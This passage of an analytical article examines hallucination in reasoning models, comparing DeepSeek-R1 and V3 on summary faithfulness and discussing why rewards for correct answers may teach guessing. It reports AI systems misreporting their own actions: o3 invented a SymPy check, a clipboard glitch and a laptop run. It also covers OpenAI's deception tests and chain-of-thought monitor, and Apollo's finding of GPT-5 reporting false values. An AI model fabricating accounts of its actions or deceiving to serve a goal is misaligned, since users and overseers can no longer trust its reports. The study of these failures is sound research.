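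The counts below are based on an assumed 1,000 summaries per model. The leaderboard page mentions 1,000 documents, of which the ranking used 831, but the percentages in Vectara's post fit a total of about 1,000 better. On that assumption, HHEM flagged about 143 of R1's summaries, while the panels flagged between 31 and 44. For V3, HHEM flagged 39 and the panels 20 to 30. The results therefore differed mainly for R1, by roughly 100 summaries.

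HHEM's gap of 10.4 percentage points is about four times its margin of error, so chance cannot explain it. The panels' gaps of 1.1 to 1.4 points are less certain, because each is slightly smaller than its margin of error of 1.4 to 1.6 points. As with SimpleQA, though, this calculation may overstate the margin. All three panels found a higher rate for R1, but their results are not independent, because they judged the same summaries and any two panels share a judge. Vectara's claim that R1's rate was significantly higher under every method is too strong for the panels.

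HHEM gave o1, the reasoning model, a higher hallucination rate than GPT-4o, but all three panels gave it a lower one. The gap was about nine summaries in 1,000 under HHEM and about five under each panel, so any of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-4o judged its own summaries in two of the panels, but the panel without it also gave o1 the lower rate. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes models less faithful to a source.

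Vectara's second post, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, added two more pairs, which only HHEM scored. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 1.3%, and its "thinking" version 1.8%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a rate of 3.0%, and its reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview 16.1%. The reasoning model had the higher HHEM rate in all four pairs, by more than 10 points in two and less than 1 point in the other two. If reasoning itself caused the additions, the gaps would probably be more even. Differences in how each company trained its model explain the uneven gaps more easily.

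### How far to trust HHEM

Vectara tried to explain the fourfold jump in hallucinations that HHEM measured by examining the scores behind its verdicts. The median score was 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, so the typical summary from either model was well supported. But R1's mean was lower (0.82 against 0.92), and its scores varied much more (a standard deviation of 0.23 against 0.06). Vectara suggested that R1 produced many borderline cases, which HHEM counted as hallucinations.

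A rough calculation casts doubt on this. Suppose the 14.3% of R1's summaries that HHEM flagged had borderline scores of about 0.5, and the rest scored about 0.91. The mean would be 0.85 and the standard deviation about 0.14. If the flagged summaries instead averaged about 0.28, the mean would match the reported 0.82, and the standard deviation would be about 0.22, close to the reported figure. HHEM therefore probably gave many of these summaries clearly low scores, even though the panels accepted most of them.

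Tests against human labels give mixed results on which judge is better. In its post introducing *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara reported that HHEM's F1 score was over 30% better than GPT-4's on part of a labelled dataset called RAGTruth. F1 combines the share of hallucinations a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, later compared the open version of HHEM with newer models on four labelled datasets. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. Random guessing scores 50%. HHEM averaged 65.8%, and GPT-4o with the FACTS instructions averaged 76.6%.

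On FaithBench, the hardest of the four datasets, HHEM scored 52.6% and GPT-4o scored 65.9%. The comparison is somewhat biased against HHEM, because researchers had chosen the FaithBench articles partly for disagreements between HHEM and other detectors. Tamber and colleagues also left out the FaithBench summaries whose worst fault was a benign hallucination, an addition that the source does not support but that is true or acceptable to a reader. "South Korean" in the *Weekly Idol* summary is an example. GPT-4o's lead on FaithBench therefore does not show which judge is better at spotting benign hallucinations, which were central to R1's result.

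### Giving R1's reasoning to V3

Vectara also tested whether R1's reasoning was causing the additions. For each article, it put R1's chain of thought into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it to write a concise summary. In a separate test, it added "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt. It evaluated the results with HHEM.

| Model writing the summary | Reasoning before the summary | Hallucination rate |
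|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | none requested | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | its own, step by step | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | taken from R1 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | its own | 14.3% |

Only the step-by-step instruction clearly reduced V3's rate, although Vectara wrote that both changes had. With the other change, the rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%, a difference of about six summaries in 1,000, which is well within the range of chance.

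Still, the step-by-step instruction lowered V3's rate, which counts against the explanation that working through intermediate steps generally leads models away from the source. V3's rate also did not move towards 14.3% when it was given R1's chains of thought, as it should have if they contained additions that any model would copy into its summary.

However, the experiment does not rule out R1's own reasoning as the cause, because the two models may use the same chain of thought differently. For example, R1's chain might mention that *Weekly Idol* is South Korean, and R1 might include that in its answer while V3 leaves it out. To find out, Vectara would have had to test R1 with its reasoning switched off, but it reported no such test. A rate near 14% would have suggested that the cause was the way R1 writes its answers, and a rate near 4% that it was the reasoning.

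The experiment also does not show that training a model to reason is harmless. A few steps written on request differ from the long chains that R1 learned to write through reinforcement learning, and that training may also have changed how R1 writes summaries. Ofer Mendelevitch, Vectara's head of developer relations, took this view in February 2025, telling Semafor that a developer training a model to reason must take care to preserve its other abilities, and that DeepSeek had not done this as well as others. He expected the company to fix the problem soon.

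### What people found in 50 pairs of summaries

Vectara randomly selected 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. Five human annotators then read both summaries of each article.

| Annotators' verdict | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a hallucination | 46 | 19 |
| Of these, benign | 33 | 7 |
| Of these, not benign | 13 | 12 |

R1 had 27 more summaries with hallucinations than V3, and benign cases account for 26 of them.

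Vectara's other examples are similar to "South Korean", and the added details were all correct. R1 described the 2011 film *Rio* as animated, wrote "cannabis" where an article mentioned only plants in a "grow house", and named COVID-19 where an article gave case numbers for an unnamed disease.

HHEM flagged about 143 of R1's summaries and 39 of V3's. Vectara drew its sample from articles on which HHEM flagged only one of the two models' summaries. Those articles account for the whole gap between the totals, since articles on which HHEM flagged both summaries or neither don't affect the difference. The sample is therefore well suited to explaining the gap, and it suggests that most of the gap consists of benign additions.

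The sample can't be used to estimate how often either model hallucinates in general, because it excluded the more than 800 articles, out of roughly 1,000, for which HHEM passed both summaries. The 92% of sampled R1 summaries that contained hallucinations (46 of 50) is therefore not R1's overall rate. The similar counts for harmful additions, 13 and 12, also don't establish that the two models make them equally often. Even for the kind of article in the sample, the margin of error on that comparison is about 17 percentage points. Vectara warned that its selection method may have inflated the benign share of R1's hallucinations, which was 72%.

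The check also suggests that HHEM misses many hallucinations. Vectara reported that HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. If those are shares of the 50 summaries from each model, HHEM must have passed between 40 and 46 of V3's, and the annotators found hallucinations in 12 to 15 of those, or about three in ten. This estimate is tentative, because some of the rates Vectara gives for other judges, such as 17% and 63%, cannot come from a single count of 50 summaries. If HHEM missed nearly as many on other articles, V3's true rate would be far above 3.9%, and the real ratio between the models would be smaller than 3.7. But these articles may be unusually prone to additions, since one as short as the *Weekly Idol* article gives a model very little to summarize.

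Vectara presented the 88% agreement as evidence that HHEM is better than language-model judges. But the annotators found hallucinations in 46 of R1's 50 summaries, so a judge that flagged all 50 would have agreed with them 92% of the time.

The results for the language-model judges help explain the panels' low rates. A judge using the FACTS instructions agreed with the annotators on only 17% of R1's summaries. When Vectara also told the judge to examine each summary sentence by sentence, agreement rose to 78%. The panels therefore probably overlooked many small additions that they would have caught by reading more closely.

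Benign additions are difficult to judge consistently, even with human-labelled examples. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, in which a language model judges a summary after being shown how people labelled other summaries of the same article. FaithBench contains 84 summaries whose worst fault was benign according to most annotators. FaithJudge accepted 50 of them and rejected 34. When the researchers added "benign" as a third possible verdict, FaithJudge chose it for only 10.

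Benign additions are not always harmless. R1 was told to summarize the passage, and someone reading the cannabis summary could not tell whether the police had named the plants or R1 had inferred what they were. The additions were correct only because R1's background knowledge was correct. On an obscure or very recent subject, R1 could add false statements in the same way.

### Why R1 might add more

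Vectara called R1's behaviour "overhelping", meaning that R1 adds relevant information even when told to keep to the source. The term describes the pattern in the 50 pairs well. Vectara said it could only hypothesize that R1's training caused the pattern.

The history of the two models supports that suspicion. R1 and the V3 chat model share only their base model and some of their later training, although Semafor described R1 as built on V3. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, about 600,000 of the 800,000 examples in R1's last round of supervised training involved reasoning. The difference between the two models' summaries must come from the later training they do not share or from R1's use of a chain of thought.

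Two details in the paper fit the idea of overhelping. For general tasks, DeepSeek designed the example chains of thought to start by considering the user's situation and needs, including unstated ones. The helpfulness scores in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning depended on how useful and relevant an answer was to the user. A model trained this way could well learn to add context that the user didn't ask for.

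The evidence for this is circumstantial. DeepSeek used similar preference data when training V3, so the helpfulness rewards may not distinguish the two models. If R1's chains of thought encouraged additions, V3 would probably have added more when given them. Summary length is another possible cause, because a longer summary has more room for additions, but Vectara gave no lengths in its posts on R1. Testing R1's intermediate versions on the same articles would show at which stage of training the rate rose.

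### DeepSeek's own tests of factual knowledge

R1's additions to summaries do not mean that it knew fewer facts than V3. DeepSeek tested both models and the experimental R1-Zero on SimpleQA and on Chinese SimpleQA, a similar test in Chinese. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Test | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
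| Chinese SimpleQA | not reported | 68.0 | 66.4 | 63.7 |

R1 answered 5.2 more questions per 100 correctly than V3 on SimpleQA and 4.3 fewer on the Chinese test. Both models started from the same base, so R1 probably did better on SimpleQA because it was better at retrieving facts the base model had already learned. That would fit the summary results, in which most of R1's additions were true.

On FRAMES, a test of questions that require finding information in long texts, R1 scored 82.5% and V3 73.3%. Such a test mainly checks whether the model finds the right answer, so a model can do well on it and still add unsupported details to a summary.

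The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that DeepSeek gave V3 more training text on Chinese knowledge, which may partly explain why both models did so much better on the Chinese test. R1 still scored lower than V3 on that test. DeepSeek attributed this mainly to R1's tendency to refuse certain questions after reinforcement learning for safety, and wrote that R1 could have scored over 70% without that training.

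DeepSeek did not publish the number of refusals, and two of its other results make this explanation less certain. R1-Zero had no safety training, yet it also scored below V3 on the Chinese test. And with DeepSeek's external safety filter switched off, R1 refused 5.6% of 1,120 questions about dangerous or offensive subjects, while V3 refused 8.1%. Neither result disproves the explanation, because R1-Zero also lacked the rest of R1's later training, and questions about dangerous subjects differ from ordinary questions of fact.

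If DeepSeek is right, safety training turned more than 6 correct R1 answers per 100 questions on the Chinese test into refusals. R1 would then have given at most about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with at most 32 for V3, so its lower accuracy does not mean that it gave more wrong answers. Without counts of abstentions, neither test shows which model gave more wrong answers from memory.

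## False claims about the model's own actions

A model can give a correct answer while falsely saying that it ran a program, read a file or looked at an image. For example, it might multiply two numbers correctly without running any code and then say it used Python. SimpleQA would count that answer as correct. To catch the false claim, a tester has to know which tools the model had and whether it used them.

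Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, studied false claims by an early version of o3 about its own actions and published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. In the best-known example, a tester asked o3, which had no tool for running code, for a random prime number. o3 gave a number and, when questioned, wrote that there was overwhelming statistical evidence that it was prime. When pressed further, o3 wrote that it had checked the number with SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, and it displayed supposed output from the program, including performance figures.

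The number was divisible by 3. When the tester pointed this out, o3, which had never run a program, replied that it had mistyped the number and lost the real prime to a clipboard glitch. It added that it could not recover the prime because it had already closed the interpreter.

Offering a composite number as a prime is an ordinary mistake. The model's statements about the SymPy check, the clipboard and the interpreter were false claims about its own actions, and they would have been false even if the number had been prime. They also made the mistake harder to find, because a user who reads that a program has confirmed an answer has less reason to check it.

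### How Transluce counted

Transluce began with human testers, then automated the search using investigators built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These investigators conversed with the models under test and tried to elicit false claims about the models' own actions. Each combination of model and setting produced between 400 and 2,000 conversations, which another language model graded.

The reasoning models o3, o1 and o3-mini falsely claimed to have used code more often than the non-reasoning models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. In 71 conversations, o3 said it had used an external laptop. In one of these, it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro and then copied the numbers into its answer.

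Transluce warned readers not to take its figures as general rates. The investigators were looking for false claims, so the conversations gave the models far more chances to make them than ordinary use does. The models also had no code tool in these tests, whereas o3 in ChatGPT can run Python, so its claim to have run a program there may well be true. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute figures because all of them faced the same kind of investigator. It suggests that the problem is more common in OpenAI's reasoning models, including o1 and o3-mini, which came before o3.

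### Reasoning that the model can no longer read

Some of Transluce's possible explanations apply to hallucination in general, such as its point that rewarding correct answers may encourage guessing. Another applies only to questions about what the model did. After a reasoning model answers a message, the software removes its chain of thought from the conversation. If the user then asks how the model found its answer, the model has access only to the visible text. It may have guessed the number after a few lines of mental arithmetic, but it can no longer access those lines, so it produces a plausible account instead, which for a number that looks like a large prime involves a computer program.

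This would help explain the gap between the two groups of models. GPT-4o has no hidden chain of thought that could be discarded, so everything it wrote while working out an answer is still in the conversation.

The hypothesis explains why the model lacks its earlier reasoning, but not why it invents an answer instead of saying that the reasoning is no longer available. The hypothesis also cannot account for false claims in a first answer, before any reasoning has been removed. OpenAI reported such cases in its 2024 system card for o1. A monitor flagged 0.8% of o1-preview's responses as deceptive, and the apparently intentional hallucinations among them mostly occurred when users asked for references that the model could not look up. In those cases, the chain of thought contained signs that the reference was made up.

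Halstead and Westover offer an argument that would also cover first answers. In their example, a user tells a model in training to solve a problem by a particular method, but the model reaches an answer by a different one and has no time to start again. It can admit this or claim to have followed the instructions. If nobody can detect the false claim, it earns more reward than the admission, so training favours models that make it. This is an argument about incentives, not an experiment, but it differs in predicting that a model may misreport its reasoning even when that reasoning is still available to it.

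Transluce proposed testing its explanation by varying whether the model can see its earlier reasoning. If false accounts became much rarer when the reasoning stayed in the conversation, missing information would be an important cause. Otherwise, the cause would have to be something else, such as the incentives that Halstead and Westover describe.

Nobody appears to have published that test. In the closest work, *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) deleted the reasoning from earlier turns of long tool-use sessions. They tested eight openly available reasoning models, most of them on 794 tasks, and compared sessions that kept all earlier reasoning with sessions that lost some or all of it. Depending on the model, losing all of it changed the share of tasks completed by anywhere from a 51.3-point drop to a 3.9-point gain. Some models rely heavily on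 earlier reasoning and others hardly at all, so testing the Transluce hypothesis on one model would not settle it for the rest.

But Li and colleagues scored whether the models finished their tasks, not whether they described their work truthfully. Their sessions also kept every tool call and its result, so the models had a record of what they had done. The prime number conversation had no tool calls to record. A direct test may be more practical now than in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI recommends that developers keep earlier reasoning between turns, while DeepSeek advises discarding it.

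### Tools that are not there

Transluce also suggested that a reasoning model may claim to use tools it had during training but no longer has. OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, including one that runs Python. A model that has learned to solve hard problems by running code may still write as though it had run some after a tester removes the tool. Describing a program it hasn't run might also help the model reach the right answer in training, by organising the calculation.

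Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on something close to this in *The Reasoning Trap*. For each of 296 tools, they wrote a request that only that tool could satisfy, such as asking for the current time in a particular village, and then withheld the tool. They counted a model as hallucinating if it invented a tool or a tool's output. In a variant, they gave the model one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, and counted using that tool as hallucinating too. The variant is further from Transluce's subject, because a model that misuses a real calculator has not invented an action.

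The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, which hallucinated on 34.8% of the requests when it had no tools. They trained two copies on tasks that require tools, using the same data and reward. The hallucination rate rose to 41.4% for the copy that went straight to the tool call and to 90.2% for the copy that had to write out its reasoning before acting.

Yin and colleagues concluded that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step, rather than with reinforcement learning in general. However, the copy that reasoned also became much better at the training tasks, with a final score of 0.45 against 0.28 for the copy that did not, so it may simply have acquired a stronger habit of calling tools. It is harder for such a habit to explain why training on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also raised the hallucination rate.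 That result also means that memory of tools from training cannot fully explain the imagined tools.

Comparing the same model with and without a chain of thought showed a much weaker effect. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer either way. Without tools, turning on the chain of thought raised the hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4% in the smaller model tested and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the larger one. With 296 requests, both differences could be due to chance. The only clear rise was in the smaller model when it had an irrelevant tool, from 36.2% to 56.8%. Writing out a chain of thought therefore seems to matter less than how a developer trained the model to write one. Without tools, both Qwen3 models hallucinated far less often than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct even when they reasoned, so a reasoning model can usually respond that it lacks the tools it needs. That advantage disappeared when the models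 had an irrelevant tool. The reasoning Qwen3 models then hallucinated on 56.8% and 50.7% of requests, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 54.7%.

### Missing images and broken tools

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its *GPT-5 System Card* acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks it had not, or fabricated prior experiences. The company calls this deception, which it defines as an answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. The definition does not require an intention to mislead.

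One OpenAI test uses CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, with the images removed. The right response is to say that the image is missing. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Because the image is missing from the first message, discarded reasoning from earlier turns cannot explain o3's result.

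OpenAI also gave the models a web browser that returned only errors, and programming tasks that were impossible to complete. The table shows the percentage of responses OpenAI counted as deceptive. The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025). All the GPT-5 models in the table are the versions that reason before answering.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
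|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv without images | 87 | 9 | 34 | 89 or 54 |
| Broken browsing tools | 61 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47 | 17 | 18 | 26 |
| Sample of ChatGPT traffic | 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 1.6 |

The fall from o3 to GPT-5 is far too large to be chance, but the tests closely resemble GPT-5's training. OpenAI trained the model on impossible coding tasks, on tasks with its tools disabled and on requests with essential content deleted, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. GPT-5 improved much less on AbstentionBench, a test by other researchers that uses questions a model should decline to answer. GPT-5 recognised 53% of these questions, compared with 44% for o3.

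The improvement on missing images did not last either. OpenAI separated GPT-5.2's results for prompts with strict output requirements, such as an instruction to reply only with an integer, from those for more lenient prompts. GPT-5.2 attempted an answer in 88.8% of the strict cases and 54% of the lenient ones. OpenAI's partial explanation was that the model prioritized following the format over abstaining. This is reasonable for the strict cases, where saying that the image is missing would break the instruction, but it does not explain why the lenient rate also rose, from 34.1% for GPT-5.1.

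A bare "7" in reply to such a question is also a less serious fault than the story about the clipboard, because it only implies that the model has read the chart. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 figures may not be strictly comparable, because the December test counted any attempt at an answer, while the August test counted responses that a grader classified as deceptive.

### Deception in ordinary use

The last row of the table comes closest to what users encounter. OpenAI used a language model to monitor a large set of conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic. The monitor read each chain of thought and flagged responses that appeared deceptive, about one in 21 for o3 and one in 48 for GPT-5.

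On an internal set of examples, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If it did equally well on real traffic, its false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, and the true rates would be about 4.6% and 2.0%. If deception is rarer in real traffic than in OpenAI's examples, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags, and the true rates would be lower. The monitor can also miss a false claim that leaves no sign in the chain of thought.

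Only some of these cases are false claims about actions. OpenAI's list includes misreporting what a tool returned and claiming to work in the background, but also inventing facts or citations and sounding more certain in the answer than in the reasoning. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.4, it expanded the category to include asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, both of which it had seen in GPT-5.1.

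In an outside evaluation, o3 was more deceptive than GPT-5 on average, but not in every test. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which a model can serve its goal by reporting a false value. When the instructions strongly stressed the goal, GPT-5 reported the false value in 21% of runs and o3 in 1%.

None of these percentages measures factual recall. A model that knew almost nothing could pass the CharXiv test by saying that the image was missing instead of describing a chart it never received. The traffic monitor compares an answer with the reasoning behind it, so if both give the same wrong year for a treaty, there is no mismatch to flag. On SimpleQA, which does test recall, GPT-5's share of wrong answers was only 6 points below o3's.

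## The argument that rewarding only correct answers teaches guessing

One explanation for the wrong answers of o3 is that its training paid for correct answers and never charged for wrong ones. The argument has four premises:

1. During training, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0.
2. Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right earns more on average than an abstention.
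3. Training makes the behaviour that earns more points more frequent.
4. The habit of guessing carries over to factual questions outside the training tasks.

If all four hold, the model comes to guess at facts it does not know, and many of its guesses are wrong.

### The arithmetic of a guess

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability *c* of being right, and the model's confidence matches that probability. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, answering scores *c* on average. Answering therefore scores higher than abstaining whenever *c* is above zero. For example, guessing 10 September as a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

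Now let a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The average score for answering becomes

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying the expected score by (1 − *t*) gives *c* − *t*, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence *c* exceeds *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a confidence of 0.4 would then score 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 on average by answering, so it should abstain. Without the penalty, it would score 0.4 on average and should answer.

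This is Wei and colleagues' scoring rule, with their penalty *p* written as *t*/(1 − *t*). The break-even penalty of about 0.7 for o3's extra answers on PersonQA corresponds to a *t* of about 0.41.

No single value of *t* suits every use. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on an MIT lecture, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) give the example of a wrong birthday. The error may be harmless in conversation but serious in a hospital that needs the date to verify a patient's treatment.

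### Transluce's version and OpenAI's version

In April 2025, Transluce applied the argument to o3 as one of several hypotheses about why the model made false claims. It suggested, without testing the idea, that if OpenAI rewarded only correct outcomes, training would have given o3 no incentive to say that it could not solve a problem.

In September 2025 OpenAI published a more general account, the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three co-authors. It mainly criticizes benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine grade each answer only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, and a fair answer containing factual errors 5 or 6.

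Benchmarks influence a model through the people who build it, whereas a reward in training changes the model directly. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the paper that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which *Nature* published online in April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues write that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. A method that makes a model abstain more tends to lower its accuracy, so developers have a reason to reject it.

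The two versions also differ on reasoning models. Transluce's hypothesis concerns models trained on outcomes, so it could explain why reasoning models would guess more than others. OpenAI's paper covers language models in general and does not claim that reasoning makes guessing worse. It says only that search and reasoning do not fully solve the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to settle the answer. In the paper's one direct comparison, reasoning helped. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and reliably counted one.

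OpenAI came closer to Transluce's position when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It wrote that reasoning models, to achieve a high reward in training, may learn to be "overly confident about an uncertain answer". The remark carries some weight because OpenAI trained o3. But OpenAI illustrated it with its test on missing images, not a test of factual recall.

### Why the guesses are often wrong

Guessing does little harm if the guesses are usually right. The first half of OpenAI's paper explains why a model that has only learned to continue text will get many facts wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

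The proof compares writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Take a collection of plausible statements, half of them drawn from the training text and half chosen at random from the errors. A language model can sort them if a tester counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

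error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. It is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training text give to the statements above the threshold.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements and δ is zero, at least 19% of the birthday statements it writes will be wrong. Learning to predict text keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

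A model can learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. In a simplified setting with arbitrary facts like these, the paper shows that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Facts that appear only once matter because their number indicates how many other facts are missing from the text.

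The theory's notion of truth is narrow. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework of Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which this work builds, defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the kind of text the model learned from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. OpenAI's paper separates valid statements from errors in advance, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors.

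This half of the paper applies only to base models. Later training can teach a model to abstain, which makes δ large and removes the lower limit on errors. If o1 had tended to withhold answers about obscure facts, the proof therefore helps explain why o3's added guesses were often wrong, but not why o3 made them.

### Whether training pays for guesses

The first premise holds for much of R1's training. DeepSeek's rules for mathematics, code and logic problems rewarded correct results and gave wrong results and abstentions the same lower reward. In the last stage, those rules still applied to such problems, but reward models scored answers to general requests on qualities such as helpfulness. A reward model could rank an honest "I don't know" above a flawed attempt or, like WildBench's scale, below it.

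OpenAI has not published o3's reward. The most specific public account of what changed afterwards is TBPN Digest's *Max Schwarzer on GPT-5's post-training breakthrough* (2025), a second-hand summary of an interview with the OpenAI researcher. According to the summary, Schwarzer attributed hallucination to a broken reward function and said that a model stops asserting false information once training reliably penalizes it. This suggests that o3's training did not reliably penalize false answers, but it does not establish what o3's reward was.

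Given such a reward, the second premise follows almost by definition. OpenAI's paper proves it for any grader that scores answers 1 or 0 and abstentions always 0. As long as some answer would earn the point, at least one possible answer has a chance above zero of earning it, so its expected score is higher than the zero for abstaining. The proof does not establish how large the advantage is, and for a stranger's birthday it is tiny.

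DeepSeek's training algorithm shows how rewarding only correct answers would teach a model to guess. Suppose the model writes 16 replies to a hard question, of which one is right, seven are wrong and eight are abstentions. The table gives each reply's advantage, its score relative to the group, with and without a 3-point penalty for wrong answers. A positive advantage makes a reply more likely in future.

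| Reply | Number | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +3.87 | +1.44 |
| Wrong | 7 | −0.26 | −1.12 |
| Abstention | 8 | −0.26 | +0.80 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, training discourages abstaining exactly as much as answering wrongly, and it strongly encourages the one guess that succeeded. Adding the penalty makes training encourage abstaining.

However, training discourages abstention mostly on questions that the model can sometimes answer. If none of the 16 replies to a question is right, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Sixteen random guesses at a birthday would include the right date only about 4% of the time. Training also cannot make abstentions rarer if the model never abstains, for example because it always attempts mathematics problems. OpenAI has not said how often its models abstained during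 training.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. OpenAI's paper reprints results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers closely matched how often they were right before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. However, GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, and Wei and colleagues later found that how consistently the reasoning model o1-preview gave the same answer was a fairly good guide to whether it was right.

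### Why o1 still abstained

The main difficulty for the argument is o1. OpenAI also trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, yet it gave no answer to more than a third of PersonQA's questions, compared with about one in twelve for o3. If rewarding only correct answers is enough to stop a model from abstaining, o1 should have stopped too. To explain why o3 abstains less, the argument needs some other difference between the two models.

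One possible explanation is the amount of training. OpenAI used about ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning in developing o3, and a small incentive to guess could have a larger effect with longer training. But from o1-mini to o3-mini, abstention fell sharply on SimpleQA and rose on PersonQA. A steadily growing tendency to guess should have lowered abstention on both, unless something else in the training or the tests had the opposite effect.

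The training tasks may also have differed. OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, and a model that can look up facts needs to decline fewer questions. If o3 learned to rely on tools, it might keep answering when tested without them. A third possibility is that OpenAI trained o1 separately to decline uncertain questions and did less of this with o3. In that case, both models may have had the same incentive to guess, but o3 had less training to counteract it.

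OpenAI has not disclosed enough to choose between these possibilities. It could narrow them down by putting the same factual questions to versions of o3 saved at successive stages of training. If the model declined to answer steadily less often during reinforcement learning, that would support the guessing argument, while a sudden drop at another stage would suggest a different cause.

Benchmarks alone cannot explain why some models guess more than others, because every company faces much the same ones. Anthropic's Claude models declined far more questions than o3 did in OpenAI's tests, so a developer can evidently keep a model cautious despite the benchmarks. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 almost never abstained on SimpleQA although neither was a reasoning model, which shows that a model can lack caution without o3's kind of training. Reinforcement learning does not make guessing unavoidable either,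 since the small reasoning version of GPT-5 declined to answer about half the questions on SimpleQA.

### From mathematics to facts about people

The fourth premise, that the habit carries over, is an assumption. In mathematics and programming, more work can often turn a failed attempt into a correct one, but it can't produce a birthday that the model never learned. A model could learn to keep trying on equations and still decline questions about people, as o1 often did.

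One reply is that OpenAI may have included factual questions in o3's training, in which case the habit of guessing would not have to carry over from other tasks. OpenAI has not said whether it included them. Another reply is that developers who choose between versions of a model by their accuracy on factual tests will favour versions that guess about facts, whatever the training tasks were.

Third, training on one kind of task does affect behaviour on others. Yin and colleagues found that training a small model on school mathematics made it invent tools more often. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned from mathematics, code and logic, answered more SimpleQA questions correctly than its base model. Some of that gain may have come from more guessing, but it could equally have come from better recall, and DeepSeek published no abstention counts. Neither result shows that rewarding a model for solving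 equations made it guess about people.

### The 2026 tests and the critics

Kalai and colleagues added an experiment to the *Nature* version, testing a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four reasoning models on SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the results in percent. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

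| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed between 10 and 32 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with between 3 and 13 right ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models, but one who subtracted wrong answers from right ones would adopt it for all of them.

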